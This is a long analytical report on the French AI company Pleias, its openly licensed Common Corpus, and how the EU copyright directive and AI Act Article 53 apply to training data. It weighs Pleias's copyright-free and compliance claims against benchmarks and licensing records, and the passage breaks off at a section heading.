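# Pleias on copyright, data provenance and the EU AI Act's training-data rules

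## Pleias and the European rules on training data

Pleias is a French company that builds small language models, programs that learn to write and analyse text from very large collections of it. Pierre-Carl Langlais, Anastasia Stasenko and Ivan Yamshchikov founded it in Paris in 2024, according to AI World's *Scaling AI responsibly* (2025). Stasenko is chief executive, according to her speaker profile at the State of Open Con conference, and Langlais is chief technology officer. The company trains its models on text that is in the public domain or under an open licence, which it has gathered into Common Corpus, a dataset of about two trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It focuses on training data partly on principle and partly for legal reasons. In their slides *Data Commons*, Langlais and Stasenko argue that generative AI stems from an existing corpus and is not an autonomous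 intelligence, so questions of bias and language begin with the corpus. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual training sets contain large portions of copyrighted or proprietary text, which puts the lawful use of the resulting models in doubt.

Pleias concludes from its own work that developers can build language models without copyrighted material, and that fully documented open data is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The significance of both conclusions depends on what European law requires of a company that trains a model. These requirements come mainly from a 2019 copyright directive and Article 53 of the 2024 AI Act.

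### Copying, permission and the mining exceptions

Copyright gives authors, or whoever has acquired their rights, control over copying. A developer training a model downloads and stores texts, strips out their formatting and splits them into tokens, and several of these steps produce copies. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) covers such copying as text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. According to Recital 8 (recitals are the numbered explanations before an EU law's articles), anyone who copies a protected work for mining needs the rights holder's authorisation unless an exception applies. Mining mere facts does not require authorisation.

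How much this matters to a developer depends on the status of the text. Nobody holds copyright in a public-domain work, because the term has expired or protection never applied, so developers don't need permission to use it. An openly licensed work is still under copyright, which slogans about "copyright-free" training tend to obscure, but its owner has given everyone standing permission to reuse it, usually with conditions. CC BY requires users to name the author, CC BY-SA also requires them to share adaptations on the same terms, and the MIT licence for software requires them to keep the copyright notice. With all other text, such as a recent novel or an ordinary news article, the owner has reserved every right, even if anyone can read the text online for free. A developer who wants to copy it needs either an agreement with the owner or an exception in the law.

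The directive contains two such exceptions for mining. Article 3 lets universities, research institutes and cultural heritage institutions such as libraries and museums copy anything they have lawful access to in order to mine it for scientific research. Rights holders cannot opt out of this. Companies do not qualify, and neither does a research body if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Research organisations may still bring in private partners and use their tools.

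Anyone can use the exception in Article 4, including for commercial purposes, and it is the one a model developer would ordinarily rely on. It permits copying lawfully accessible works for mining and keeping the copies for as long as the mining requires. Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", which for material on the open web means by machine-readable means. Recital 18 counts a website's metadata and its terms and conditions among these, but does not specify how a crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) should recognise a reservation written in ordinary prose.

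The directive does not mention the training of language models. However, the AI Act obliges model providers to respect reservations of rights under Article 4(3), which makes little sense unless training can fall under Article 4. These reservations matter much less for a developer who uses only open text. Public-domain works have no rights holder who could opt out, and an open licence already gives the developer permission, provided they follow its conditions.

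Article 14 of the directive protects the public domain by denying new copyright or related rights to reproductions of visual art whose copyright has expired, unless the reproduction is itself an original intellectual creation. A museum that faithfully photographs an old painting therefore gains no new rights in the image. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, a commentary on the legal publisher's blog, welcomes the article for keeping copyright from extending to faithful copies. Article 14 covers only visual art, so it does not directly address scans of old books and newspapers, the kind of source a text corpus depends on.

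### Article 53 of the AI Act

Article 53(1) of the AI Act places four duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Point (a) requires technical documentation for the authorities, and point (b) requires information for companies that build the model into their products. Points (c) and (d) concern training data.

Under point (c), a provider must put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". This duty to have a policy does not entitle rights holders to payment or a list of works.

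Under point (d), a provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models. According to Recital 107, the summary should make training data more transparent so that parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, can exercise and enforce their rights. It should also be comprehensive in scope without being technically detailed, and take account of trade secrets. These aims are in tension, and the Commission had to decide how to balance them in the template.

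Article 53(2) exempts open-source providers from points (a) and (b), but they still owe the copyright policy and the public summary. To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), its architecture and information on its use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the other two duties remain because releasing a model openly does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the provider complied with copyright law. A licence for non-commercial use only does not qualify for the exemption, and neither does a model that users can reach only through the provider's paid platform. Providers may, however, offer optional paid services alongside a free model.

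### What the template requires

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (24 July 2025) covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. It also covers every source, whether or not anyone holds rights in it, so a model trained entirely on nineteenth-century books would still need a summary.

The opening part identifies the provider and the model and gives the date the model reached the EU market. It also covers the types of content, the languages, the latest date of data collection and the size of the training data. Text data falls into one of three size bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or above 10 trillion. The middle band is so wide that Common Corpus would share it with datasets a thousandth of its size. Providers do not have to disclose how they mixed their sources.

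The core of the template is a list of data sources, with a different level of detail for each kind.

| Kind of data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets compiled by third parties | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the others |
| Data under commercial licence from rights holders | Whether such agreements exist, and for which media (text, images and so on) |
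| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Data the provider crawled, or had others crawl for it | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; collection period; types of site; a list of the largest domains |
| User data | Whether prompts or data from other products went into training, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models on the market that generated it; information about any other models used |
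| Anything else, such as books the provider digitised itself | A narrative description |

The template requires providers to name the large public datasets they used for training, though secondary accounts disagree on whether datasets must be named. A dataset counts as large if, for example, its text makes up more than 3% of all the text in the public datasets used for training. A provider therefore never has to name more than 33 public text datasets, because 34 could not each exceed 3% of the total. The template's field for public datasets covers only those that a third party compiled and offers for free download. Collections that the provider assembled itself go under another heading. The Commission warns in the template that free availability does not make a dataset's contents free of rights.

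For crawled data, the provider must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large company that crawled a million domains would have to list 100,000 of them, and a small one 1,000. A newspaper that finds its domain on the list learns that the provider used its site, though not which articles. The owner of a small blog that falls below the cut would have to ask the provider, which the Commission recommends, but does not require, to answer.

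Providers have to disclose the least about licensed data, on the ground that the rights holders are parties to the contract and already know. They must disclose more about synthetic data, which is text that another AI model wrote. The provider must name the generating model if it is on the market and link to that model's own summary if one exists. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, the provider must describe the training data in general terms, if known, as far as this is needed by rights holders and to stop providers from getting around the form's other fields. Without this rule, a developer could train one model on protected books, have it write new text, and report only the new text. Data that a model only cleaned or labeled does not count as synthetic.

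The last part covers processing. The provider states whether it has signed the EU's Code of Practice and describes how it respected opt-outs, including the protocols honoured by any third parties that supplied its datasets. It also describes what it did to keep illegal content out. The summary must be public by the time the model reaches the EU market, on the provider's website and wherever it distributes the model. If the provider later trains the model on further data, it updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material.

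All of this is much less detailed than a list of works. The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether a particular book was used to train a particular model. That is for the rights holder and the provider to settle in court or in mediation.

### The Code's copyright chapter

The copyright policy has no mandatory form, but providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have since confirmed the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Pleias as a signatory. A provider that does not sign must show by other means how it complies, and can expect more requests for information.

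Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) led the work on the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*. Its first measure requires signatories to write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and make someone in the organisation responsible for it. Signatories are encouraged, but not required, to publish a summary of the policy, as NEMO, the network of European museum organisations, explains in its notice *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*.

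The next two measures govern crawling. Signatories may not circumvent effective technical protection such as paywalls, and they must exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as persistent, commercial-scale copyright infringers, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published*. Their crawlers must also obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator states which pages crawlers may fetch, and other appropriate machine-readable opt-outs. In December 2025, the Commission opened a consultation to settle which other opt-outs count, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025).

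The Code's crawling commitments cover only crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. If a signatory downloads a ready-made dataset that a third party scraped independently, ordinary copyright law still governs that material, as the law firm Bristows' *Drafting a copyright policy for the EU AI Act* notes.

### Which models, from when, and at what cost

It can be unclear whether a small model falls under Article 53. The Act defines general-purpose models by their generality, which is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses training compute as a stand-in. Under its guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only indicative. A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it can only do a narrow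 task, such as transcribing speech. An exceptionally versatile model counts as general-purpose even if it falls below the threshold. The guidelines do not bind the courts, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

For ordinary language models, the guidelines approximate the computing effort as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D the number of training tokens, counting repeats. Take a model of 3 billion parameters, the size of the largest in the family that Pleias announced in Pleias' *They Said It Couldn’t Be Done* in December 2024. One pass over two trillion tokens would cost 3.6 × 10²² operations, roughly a third of the threshold. The model would have to process about 5.6 trillion tokens to reach it. Computing effort spent on generating synthetic data does not count towards this particular line, since only operations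 that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters do. A far higher threshold, 10²⁵ operations, triggers a presumption of "systemic risk" and further duties.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reach the EU market from that date. The Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not require them to retrain a model where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, as long as they disclose and justify the gaps.

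Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover of €500 million or less, however small.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change Article 53, the fines for model providers or the 2027 deadline for older models. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* also shows no amendment. The regulation did change Article 56(6), removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the Union.

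## The claim that language models do not need copyrighted material

Pleias is disputing a view held by the large AI companies, which OpenAI set out in its *written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024) to a committee of the UK House of Lords. In the evidence, dated 5 December 2023, OpenAI wrote that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials" because copyright covers almost everything people write, including blog posts, forum posts and scraps of software code. It added that training only on public-domain books and drawings more than a century old might be an interesting experiment, but would not produce systems that meet the needs of today's citizens.

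In March 2024, Pleias first contradicted the view that language models need copyrighted training material. Its *Releasing Common Corpus* presented 500 billion words of public-domain text from cultural heritage collections as evidence that developers can train language models "on sources without copyright concerns". The release included no model, so the claim was still a prediction.

By 13 November 2024, when Pleias published *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* (2024), the corpus had grown to two trillion tokens and included openly licensed papers, code and web text. Pleias wrote that many people had said training required copyrighted data, and that the company was now "proving otherwise". It made the claim most boldly in December 2024, when it opened its announcement of the Pleias 1.0 models with the sentence "Training large language models required copyrighted data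 until it did not." Pleias 1.0 was a family of three base models with 350 million, 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters.

Langlais and colleagues were more cautious in their paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They report that two small models trained on Common Corpus perform comparably to others of their size, but concede that the corpus is currently large enough only for small models. OpenAI was referring to the leading models of 2023, so both companies could be right, depending on how capable a model has to be.

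### What the corpus contains

Common Corpus has six collections, whose sizes Langlais and colleagues give as follows.

| Collection | Main contents | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | Digitised books and newspapers | 886.0 | 44% |
| Open Government | Legal, financial and administrative documents | 407.1 | 20% |
| Open Code | Software from GitHub | 283.2 | 14% |
| Open Science | Research papers, theses and reviews | 281.2 | 14% |
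| Open Web | Wikipedia, Wikisource, YouTube transcripts, StackExchange | 73.2 | 4% |
| Open Semantic | Facts from the database Wikidata, written out as text | 68.0 | 3% |
| Total | | 1,998.6 | |

OpenAI's description of century-old books fits Open Culture fairly well, but less than half of the corpus is like that. US Patent and Trademark Office documents from 2019 to 2022 make up 200 billion tokens, a tenth of the total. The corpus has little of the casual modern prose common on the web, because Open Web is small and half of its sources are an encyclopedia and a library of old texts. Techdirt's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* reports an update that brought the corpus to more than 2.267 trillion tokens, with major additions from Asia, Africa and Brazil.

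About 1,138.5 billion of the 1,998.6 billion tokens, or 57%, are in the public domain. Roughly 610 billion more, or 31%, are copyrighted but openly licensed, counting the smaller licences that the paper lists. The largest share of these carries a CC BY licence (288 billion tokens), followed by the MIT software licence (143 billion), CC BY-SA (75 billion) and the Apache 2.0 software licence (69 billion).

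That leaves about 248 billion tokens outside the ten most common licence labels. The tenth label covers only 1.9 billion tokens, so it would take more than 130 further licences to account for the rest. Some of those tokens probably have no licence on record.

Taken literally, "without copyrighted material" is wrong, because at least three tokens in ten are copyrighted. Pleias has trained models on uncopyrighted material and on copyrighted material whose owners have given general permission. The December 2024 announcement makes this distinction, but the company is less precise elsewhere. The author note to Stasenko's *Announcing Common Corpus* and the slides by Langlais (2025), *Rethinking AI infrastructure after the synthetic turn*, both describe its data as "copyright-free".

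OpenAI's sentence has the same flaw. Its examples of copyrighted material include forum posts and code, much of which is openly licensed, so Common Corpus doesn't refute a strict reading of the sentence. The disagreement is over whether a developer can do without the text that nobody has licensed, and answering that requires looking at the models.

### How well the models perform

Langlais and colleagues trained the 350-million-parameter model on about one trillion tokens from a filtered part of the corpus. They trained the 1.2-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus once and on the filtered part three more times, about five trillion tokens in all. They compared the two with models trained on web text: Google's Gemma 3, Meta's XGLM, BLOOM from an international research project, and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI.

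| Model | MultiBLiMP | XStoryCloze | XCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 350M | 0.774 | 0.509 | 0.533 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.762 | 0.533 | 0.544 |
| XGLM 564M | 0.711 | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| BLOOM 560M | 0.683 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
| Pleias 1.2B | 0.797 | 0.526 | 0.541 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.799 | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| XGLM 1.7B | 0.710 | 0.569 | 0.574 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.699 | 0.517 | 0.518 |

MultiBLiMP tests grammar. The model is given two nearly identical sentences, one of them ungrammatical, and passes if it rates the correct one as more probable. The Pleias models do as well as Gemma 3, or slightly better at the smaller size. Models trained on open text should do well on this test, since old books and official documents are full of correct sentences. Historical languages also raise the Pleias models' average. The larger Pleias model scores 0.925 in Latin against 0.730 for Gemma 3 1B, and 0.997 against 0.847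 in Middle French. In Finnish it scores lower, at 0.809 against 0.893.

The other two tests require some common sense. In XStoryCloze the model picks the right ending for a short story, and in XCOPA it picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Both offer two choices, so random guessing gives 0.5. The larger Pleias model scored 0.526 on XStoryCloze, about what it would get by answering 5% of the questions correctly and guessing the rest at random. By the same calculation, the share for Gemma 3 1B is about 19%. On XCOPA the shares are 8% for the Pleias model and 19% for Gemma.

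All of these models do poorly on the tasks, and their scores are too close to chance to rank them precisely. But the scores don't support the word "comparable" either. The smaller Pleias model comes last in its group on both tests. The larger one beats only OLMo, a model trained mainly on English, while these tests span many languages. The results show that a model can learn grammar from open text. They provide little evidence about reasoning and none about mathematics or programming, which the three tests leave out.

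Pleias got a more favorable result from its own tournament in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers a question from documents supplied with it. The company generated synthetic questions and documents, had models answer the questions in pairs, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick the winners. It then computed Elo ratings, as in chess. Its 1.2-billion-parameter retrieval model scored 1,138, just above a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model from Meta (1,118) and well below an 8-billion-parameter one (1,270). On the usual Elo scale, it would beat the 3-billion-parameter model about 53% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model about 32%. The 350-million-parameter version scored 1,051, well above the 1-billion-parameter Llama (872).

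This result is impressive for models of this size, and customers want models that can do this task. But the comparison favoured Pleias, which had trained these two models further on billions of tokens of retrieval exercises, while the competitors were general-purpose assistants. The company published the prompts and answers, so others can at least check the judging. Small models that find their facts in supplied documents need less knowledge of their own. Retrieval is therefore a sensible niche for a developer with limited data, but a poor test of whether that data can replace the web.

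### The limit of scale

According to Langlais and colleagues, the leading openly documented models of 2025, including DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3, were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. Common Corpus is between a seventh and an eighteenth of that size. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens to train even its small, 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model.

It is less obvious why two trillion tokens should suffice only for small models. The paper describes Qwen's 36 trillion as 3,000 times the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount, a term from a 2022 study of how to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing. This implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which would make Common Corpus large enough for a model of 100 billion parameters. Developers now use far more tokens per parameter because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. A developer could therefore train a large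 model on Common Corpus, but it would probably perform worse than a competing model of the same size trained on ten times as much text.

As early as November 2024, Pleias acknowledged that even all the large open datasets together, including some made from web text, did not hold enough data for models much larger than a few billion parameters. It also conceded that creative writing, which users request most often from chatbots, is usually under copyright restrictions. The ICLR paper recommends Open Culture as a source of literary style, but that style is mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

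More open text does exist. Langlais and colleagues describe an "open data paradox" in which major sources of openly usable content are hard to find online and even rarer in the usual training sets. Web crawlers mostly collect ordinary web pages, so they may pick up a scientific paper's abstract and miss the PDF with the full text. When the team checked the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb, a popular web dataset, less than 2% of the pages overlapped with Common Corpus. The paradox is a good reason to expect the corpus to grow, but it isn't evidence that open text will ever reach 36 trillion tokens, and nobody has measured how much there is.

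The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, doubted from the start that there would be enough public-domain data. *Why datasets built on public domain might not be enough for AI*, its response to the March 2024 version of the corpus, welcomes the dataset as a way to do research without immediate fear of lawsuits, but argues that public-domain collections will never match the size of proprietary ones. Large companies have gathered data for decades and can afford both licences and court cases, so they will stay ahead if everyone else has to rely on the public domain.

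The organisation also feared that legislators would take Common Corpus as proof that AI does not need protected works, and tighten copyright. Pleias weakened the first point by adding openly licensed text eight months later, though the gap in size remained. The second point is a political worry that applies even if the models are poor, and better models would strengthen it.

### Other models trained on open text

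The best evidence for Pleias' general claim comes from another group. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe a project involving the research group EleutherAI. They assembled eight terabytes of English-language public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on one and two trillion tokens respectively.

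According to the model card *Comma v0.1-2T*, the larger training run averaged 57.4 across eleven benchmarks. Llama 2, a model of the same size with the same amount of training, averaged 55.8, and DeepSeekLLM averaged 58.8. Comma scored much higher than Llama 2 on a programming test (44.2 against 26.1) but well below it on HellaSwag (64.4 against 76.2), where a model chooses the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier research linking HellaSwag scores to coverage of personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which are scarce in their corpus. This partly supports OpenAI's claim that it could not do without certain material, including blog posts.

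With the same model size and training budget, open text can produce a model about as good as web text did in 2023. This largely answers OpenAI's statement, which dates from the same year. In *Comma v0.1 1T and 2T*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that "we finally have some promising LLMs" trained entirely on such text, six months after he had covered the Pleias models. But Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most benchmarks, and the leading models have advanced a great deal since. To reach two trillion tokens, the Comma team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times in training, and it expects such repetition to bring diminishing returns.

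Kandpal and colleagues also tested Common Corpus. They trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets, which isolates the effect of the data. The model trained on their own filtered text, from the Common Pile, beat the Common Corpus model on every benchmark, and the FineWeb model did best on most. The tests were in English, which puts a multilingual corpus at a disadvantage, and the Common Pile text had gone through extra filtering and reweighting. Still, this is the cleanest comparison available, and it shows that Common Corpus is not the strongest open dataset in English.

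Relaxing the licensing requirements slightly seems to help. *MixtureVitae* (2025) combines public-domain and permissively licensed text with synthetic data and some material that its creators consider low-risk, such as sources covered by the EU's text and data mining exceptions. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of it outperformed one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. The result supports careful sourcing, but it only partly supports Pleias' claim because some of the text has no open licence.

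Others have extended the approach to more languages. *The German Commons* (2025) provides 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German. *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, by van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (April 2026), adds 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training corpus contains, along with text from existing sets, including a further vetted part of Common Corpus. These corpora are valuable for languages that web datasets cover poorly, but they are tiny. The new Dutch text is a thousandth the size of Qwen 3's training data.

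European developers who want a stronger model may still train on web data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) presents Soofi S, whose training data comes largely from web-based collections that the chipmaker NVIDIA released. "Open" here means that anyone can download most of the data, not that the writers licensed it. The developers say the model misses the stricter standard for open data only because of Genios, a corpus that makes up 1.3% of the first training phase. Their commercial licence for Genios explicitly permits them to use the text but not to republish it.

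### Synthetic text and the laundering objection

Pleias trained Pleias 1.0 on Common Corpus and on more than 30 billion words generated by other AI models, which it described only as "models allowing for outputs reuse". Willison (2024) commented on this phrase the same week in *New Pleias 1.0 LLMs trained exclusively on openly licensed data*. He wrote that if those models had themselves been trained on unlicensed text, the practice "could be seen as a form of copyright laundering".

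The synthetic text is equal to less than 3% of the words in Common Corpus. It matters more to the results than its size suggests, because it included the exercises that prepared the two retrieval models for their tournament.

Pleias also used other models to prepare the corpus itself. Many of its books and newspapers are scans, and the software that turns scanned pages into text makes mistakes. One of Pleias' correction tools, OCRonos, is a modified version of Llama 3 8B. Langlais and colleagues say that it rarely changes correct words, but on badly damaged pages it can act as "a synthetic rewriting tool". OCRonos may therefore have generated some of the sentences in a public-domain newspaper. In his 2025 slides, Langlais wrote that big labs seem to use pirated books routinely, and pointed to the court case against Meta, which makes Llama.

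A year after Pleias 1.0, synthetic text became Pleias's main training data rather than a supplement. In November 2025 the company announced *SYNTH*, a dataset built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles that volunteers had marked as essential. Models turned these articles into about 100 billion tokens of questions, worked solutions, conversations and stories. Pleias trained two models on the dataset, Baguettotron with 321 million parameters and Monad with 56 million. Pleias says that Baguettotron is the best in its class on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and retrieval, and that it was trained on 10 to 50 times less data than models of similar or lower performance.

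Langlais argues that open sources are good but too small, and that rewriting them in many forms makes them large enough to train on. If this works, the limited amount of open data looks like a less severe problem. Pleias does not expect the method to produce a rival to GPT-5 for now.

The company answers the laundering charge by citing the terms of the generating models. According to the SYNTH announcement, the terms of major models with downloadable weights, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, no longer restrict what people do with their output. The line about reuse was in the text that Willison quoted, so part of this answer predates the objection. Langlais also argues that copyright protects original human expression, so text from a well-designed pipeline has no author and falls into the public domain by default.

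The terms settle whether Alibaba or DeepSeek could object to Pleias' use of their models, but not whether a novelist whose books were used to train Qwen could object, because a developer can only give away rights that it holds. Langlais's argument has a similar gap, because a passage without an author of its own can still copy someone else's. Starting from Wikipedia makes this less likely, though a close rewrite of an article may count as an adaptation and fall under Wikipedia's share-alike licence. Kandpal and colleagues considered it unsettled whether anyone can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text, and kept such output out of the Common Pile.

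Even if courts came to accept every step, SYNTH would be weak evidence that language models don't need copyrighted material. The comparison of training data counts only the text Baguettotron was trained on, and leaves out the trillions of tokens used to train the models that generated that text. Those models learned to explain and reason from data that their developers have not shown to be open. Pleias could test the claim properly by generating the training text with a model trained only on open text, such as Comma. A weaker model would probably generate worse training text, and the size of the drop in quality would indicate how much the unlicensed text had contributed.

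## Documented open data as a way to comply with the AI Act

Pleias relied on existing records from libraries, catalogues and uploaders to decide which works in Common Corpus were open, and applied its own rules to old books and newspapers. It did not ask each author for permission. Its promises about the AI Act, and developers' ability to rely on the text being open, depend on the records being right.

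### How Pleias decides that a text is open

For books and newspapers, Pleias accepts the guarantee of an established library where it can get one. Otherwise it applies rules that Langlais and colleagues set out in an appendix to their paper. A work by a non-US author qualifies 70 years after the author's death, so Pleias has to find out who wrote it and when they died. It fills gaps by matching names against a full copy of Wikidata. A work by a US author qualifies 95 years after publication.

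Many newspapers and some books have no identifiable author, and for these Pleias uses a cut-off of 1884. A young writer who published that year could have lived another 70 years, to 1954, and copyright would have lasted 70 years after that, to 2024. The appendix heading for this rule is "All publications after 1884", which must be a mistake, since elsewhere in the paper Pleias keeps titles from before that year. This cautious rule excludes a good deal of text that is probably out of copyright.

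Pleias also assumes that scanning a work creates no new rights. It cites Article 14 of the 2019 copyright directive and common practice among reusers such as Wikimedia Commons. Article 14 covers only visual art, so for scanned text the assumption rests mostly on common practice.

Modern text needs a licence, so Pleias selects it by its licence label. OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scientific works, lists a licence for each item and links to the original, usually a PDF. Pleias kept the items marked CC BY, CC BY-SA or public domain, which gave it 192 billion tokens. For code, it started from The Stack, a large collection of files from GitHub, and removed everything without a permissive licence. It also collected transcripts of 2,063,066 YouTube videos whose uploaders had chosen CC BY.

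Pleias has so far left out ordinary web pages with a Creative Commons notice, although they would add a lot of text. Earlier projects searched web archives for such notices but could not tell whether a notice on a blog, for example, covered one photograph, one article or the whole site. Pleias's decision to give up this text is good evidence that it takes licences seriously.

Each document in the corpus now has a record of its licence, date, title and language, with an identifier that often links to the original. But the dataset card that Pleias published in November 2024 listed six fields, none for a licence. The AI Alliance, an industry group to which Pleias belongs, promised provenance only "for each subcorpus" in its announcement, *Pleias Releases Common Corpus, The Largest Open Multilingual Dataset for LLM training*. By December 2025, Langlais was presenting document-level licensing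 as a feature of the corpus.

### Where the labels can be wrong

A licence filter doesn't catch works that were mislabelled at the source. An uploader can put CC BY on a recording that belongs to someone else, and a programmer can paste protected code into a project with an MIT licence. In both cases the licence looks valid, but the real owner never agreed to it. Langlais and colleagues estimate how well they detect phone numbers (about 85% after some extra work) but give no such figure for licences, so we can't tell how many labels are wrong.

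Some of the material in Open Culture looks too recent to be in the public domain, although Langlais and colleagues describe the whole collection that way. Its German newspapers run to 1957, and the set from Europeana, the European digital library, runs to 1990. An article first published in a German newspaper in 1957 is under copyright until at least the end of 2027, whoever wrote it. The American newspapers run to 1963, well within the 95-year limit. Older American works could lose protection early if nobody renewed the copyright, but Langlais and colleagues explicitly rule out relying on this because they lack the legal expertise. The libraries may have had good grounds for releasing these issues, and Pleias may have filtered out the latest ones, but the public-domain label alone is not enough to tell whether the collection is free of copyright.

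The paper also describes all of Open Government as public domain, but the collection includes annual reports that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies wrote those reports, and filing them does not by itself end the copyright. The description also doesn't match the corpus's labels. Open Culture and Open Government together hold 1,293 billion tokens, but only 1,139 billion tokens in the whole corpus are labelled public domain, so at least 154 billion of those in the two collections must carry a different label. Another 10 billion tokens in the corpus are labelled "Open license", which doesn't identify a licence. The AI Alliance even described the YouTube transcripts as coming from "public domain" videos.

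None of these problems is a reason to reject the corpus, and most of them are visible only because Pleias published the data and the records. A publisher who suspects that Common Corpus contains a protected newspaper can check the data, but would have to sue to find out whether a closed training set contains it.

### Attribution

Even when a work's licence is labelled correctly, anyone using the work still has to follow the licence's terms. When Pleias released its first models, Willison noted that people had already raised questions about the GitHub code and Wikipedia, because their licences require credit. Licences that require credit or a copyright notice cover at least 30% of the corpus, so the problem extends beyond those two sources.

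Pleias can give credit, though imperfectly, through the records when it distributes the dataset. The "creator" field holds the institution that published, collected or curated a document, and there is no separate field for the author. A user who wants the author's name has to follow the link or find it in the text.

A trained model cannot do even that, because it has no record of which documents shaped a given sentence. Pleias has a reasonable defence for the training itself. Creative Commons licences impose no conditions on uses that the law already permits, so if the EU's mining exception covers training, the developer need not credit the authors for it. But developers who train on ordinary web pages rely on the same exception, and open data was supposed to make it unnecessary. Pleias would need it for almost a third of its corpus. The exception also covers only copying for analysis, so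 if a model reproduces a long passage from a CC BY article, whoever publishes the output may still have to credit the author.

Pleias went much too far when it wrote on the model card for its 1.2-billion-parameter model that its models are "unable to output copyrighted content" by design. A model can reproduce passages from its training data, and some of Pleias's training data is copyrighted. Pleias can fairly promise only that most copyrighted passages its models reproduce would come from works that people may reuse under certain conditions.

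A licence also doesn't show what the copyright holder thinks about AI. Langlais and colleagues measure their work against *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, a 2025 paper that Langlais co-wrote. It recommends that dataset builders follow and record "preference signals", and they say in response that they record source addresses and licences. But a scientist who allowed reuse under CC BY in 2012 may have since asked AI crawlers to stay away, and the licence field would not show this. The licence is probably enough legally, but it only partly meets the standard Pleias chose for itself.

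### What Pleias has claimed about the Act

Pleias made its strongest claims about compliance early. On 13 November 2024, it wrote that Common Corpus "goes beyond compliance" by making the whole dataset freely available with documentation of every source. In its announcement, the AI Alliance wrote that the corpus does more than the toughest laws on training data demand, and gave the AI Act as an example. In December 2024, Pleias called its Pleias 1.0 family "the first fully EU AI Act compliant models".

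Article 53 places duties on providers of models, so a dataset cannot meet or exceed them. The claim is fair as one about disclosure, though, because publishing the full text of a training set reveals far more than the required public summary. The law firm Slaughter and May describes that summary as a common minimal baseline that providers may exceed. Pleias can publish the full text because public-domain status and open licences allow republication. The mining exception does not allow this, so a developer who relies on it generally has to keep the corpus private.

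Republication also helps keep research reproducible. Langlais and colleagues list research datasets and models that disappeared after complaints, including Books3, a collection of pirated books, and GEITje, a Dutch language model. Work built on them could no longer be reproduced. An openly licensed corpus is much less likely to disappear this way, as long as its licensing labels are correct.

The December 2024 claim was premature because the template and the final Code of Practice did not appear until July 2025. At the time, Pleias could consult the Act and a first draft of the Code, which it cited on toxic output. GENCI, the French agency that supplied computing time for the project, more accurately called the pipeline "compatible" with the Act's requirements.

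### Filling in the template

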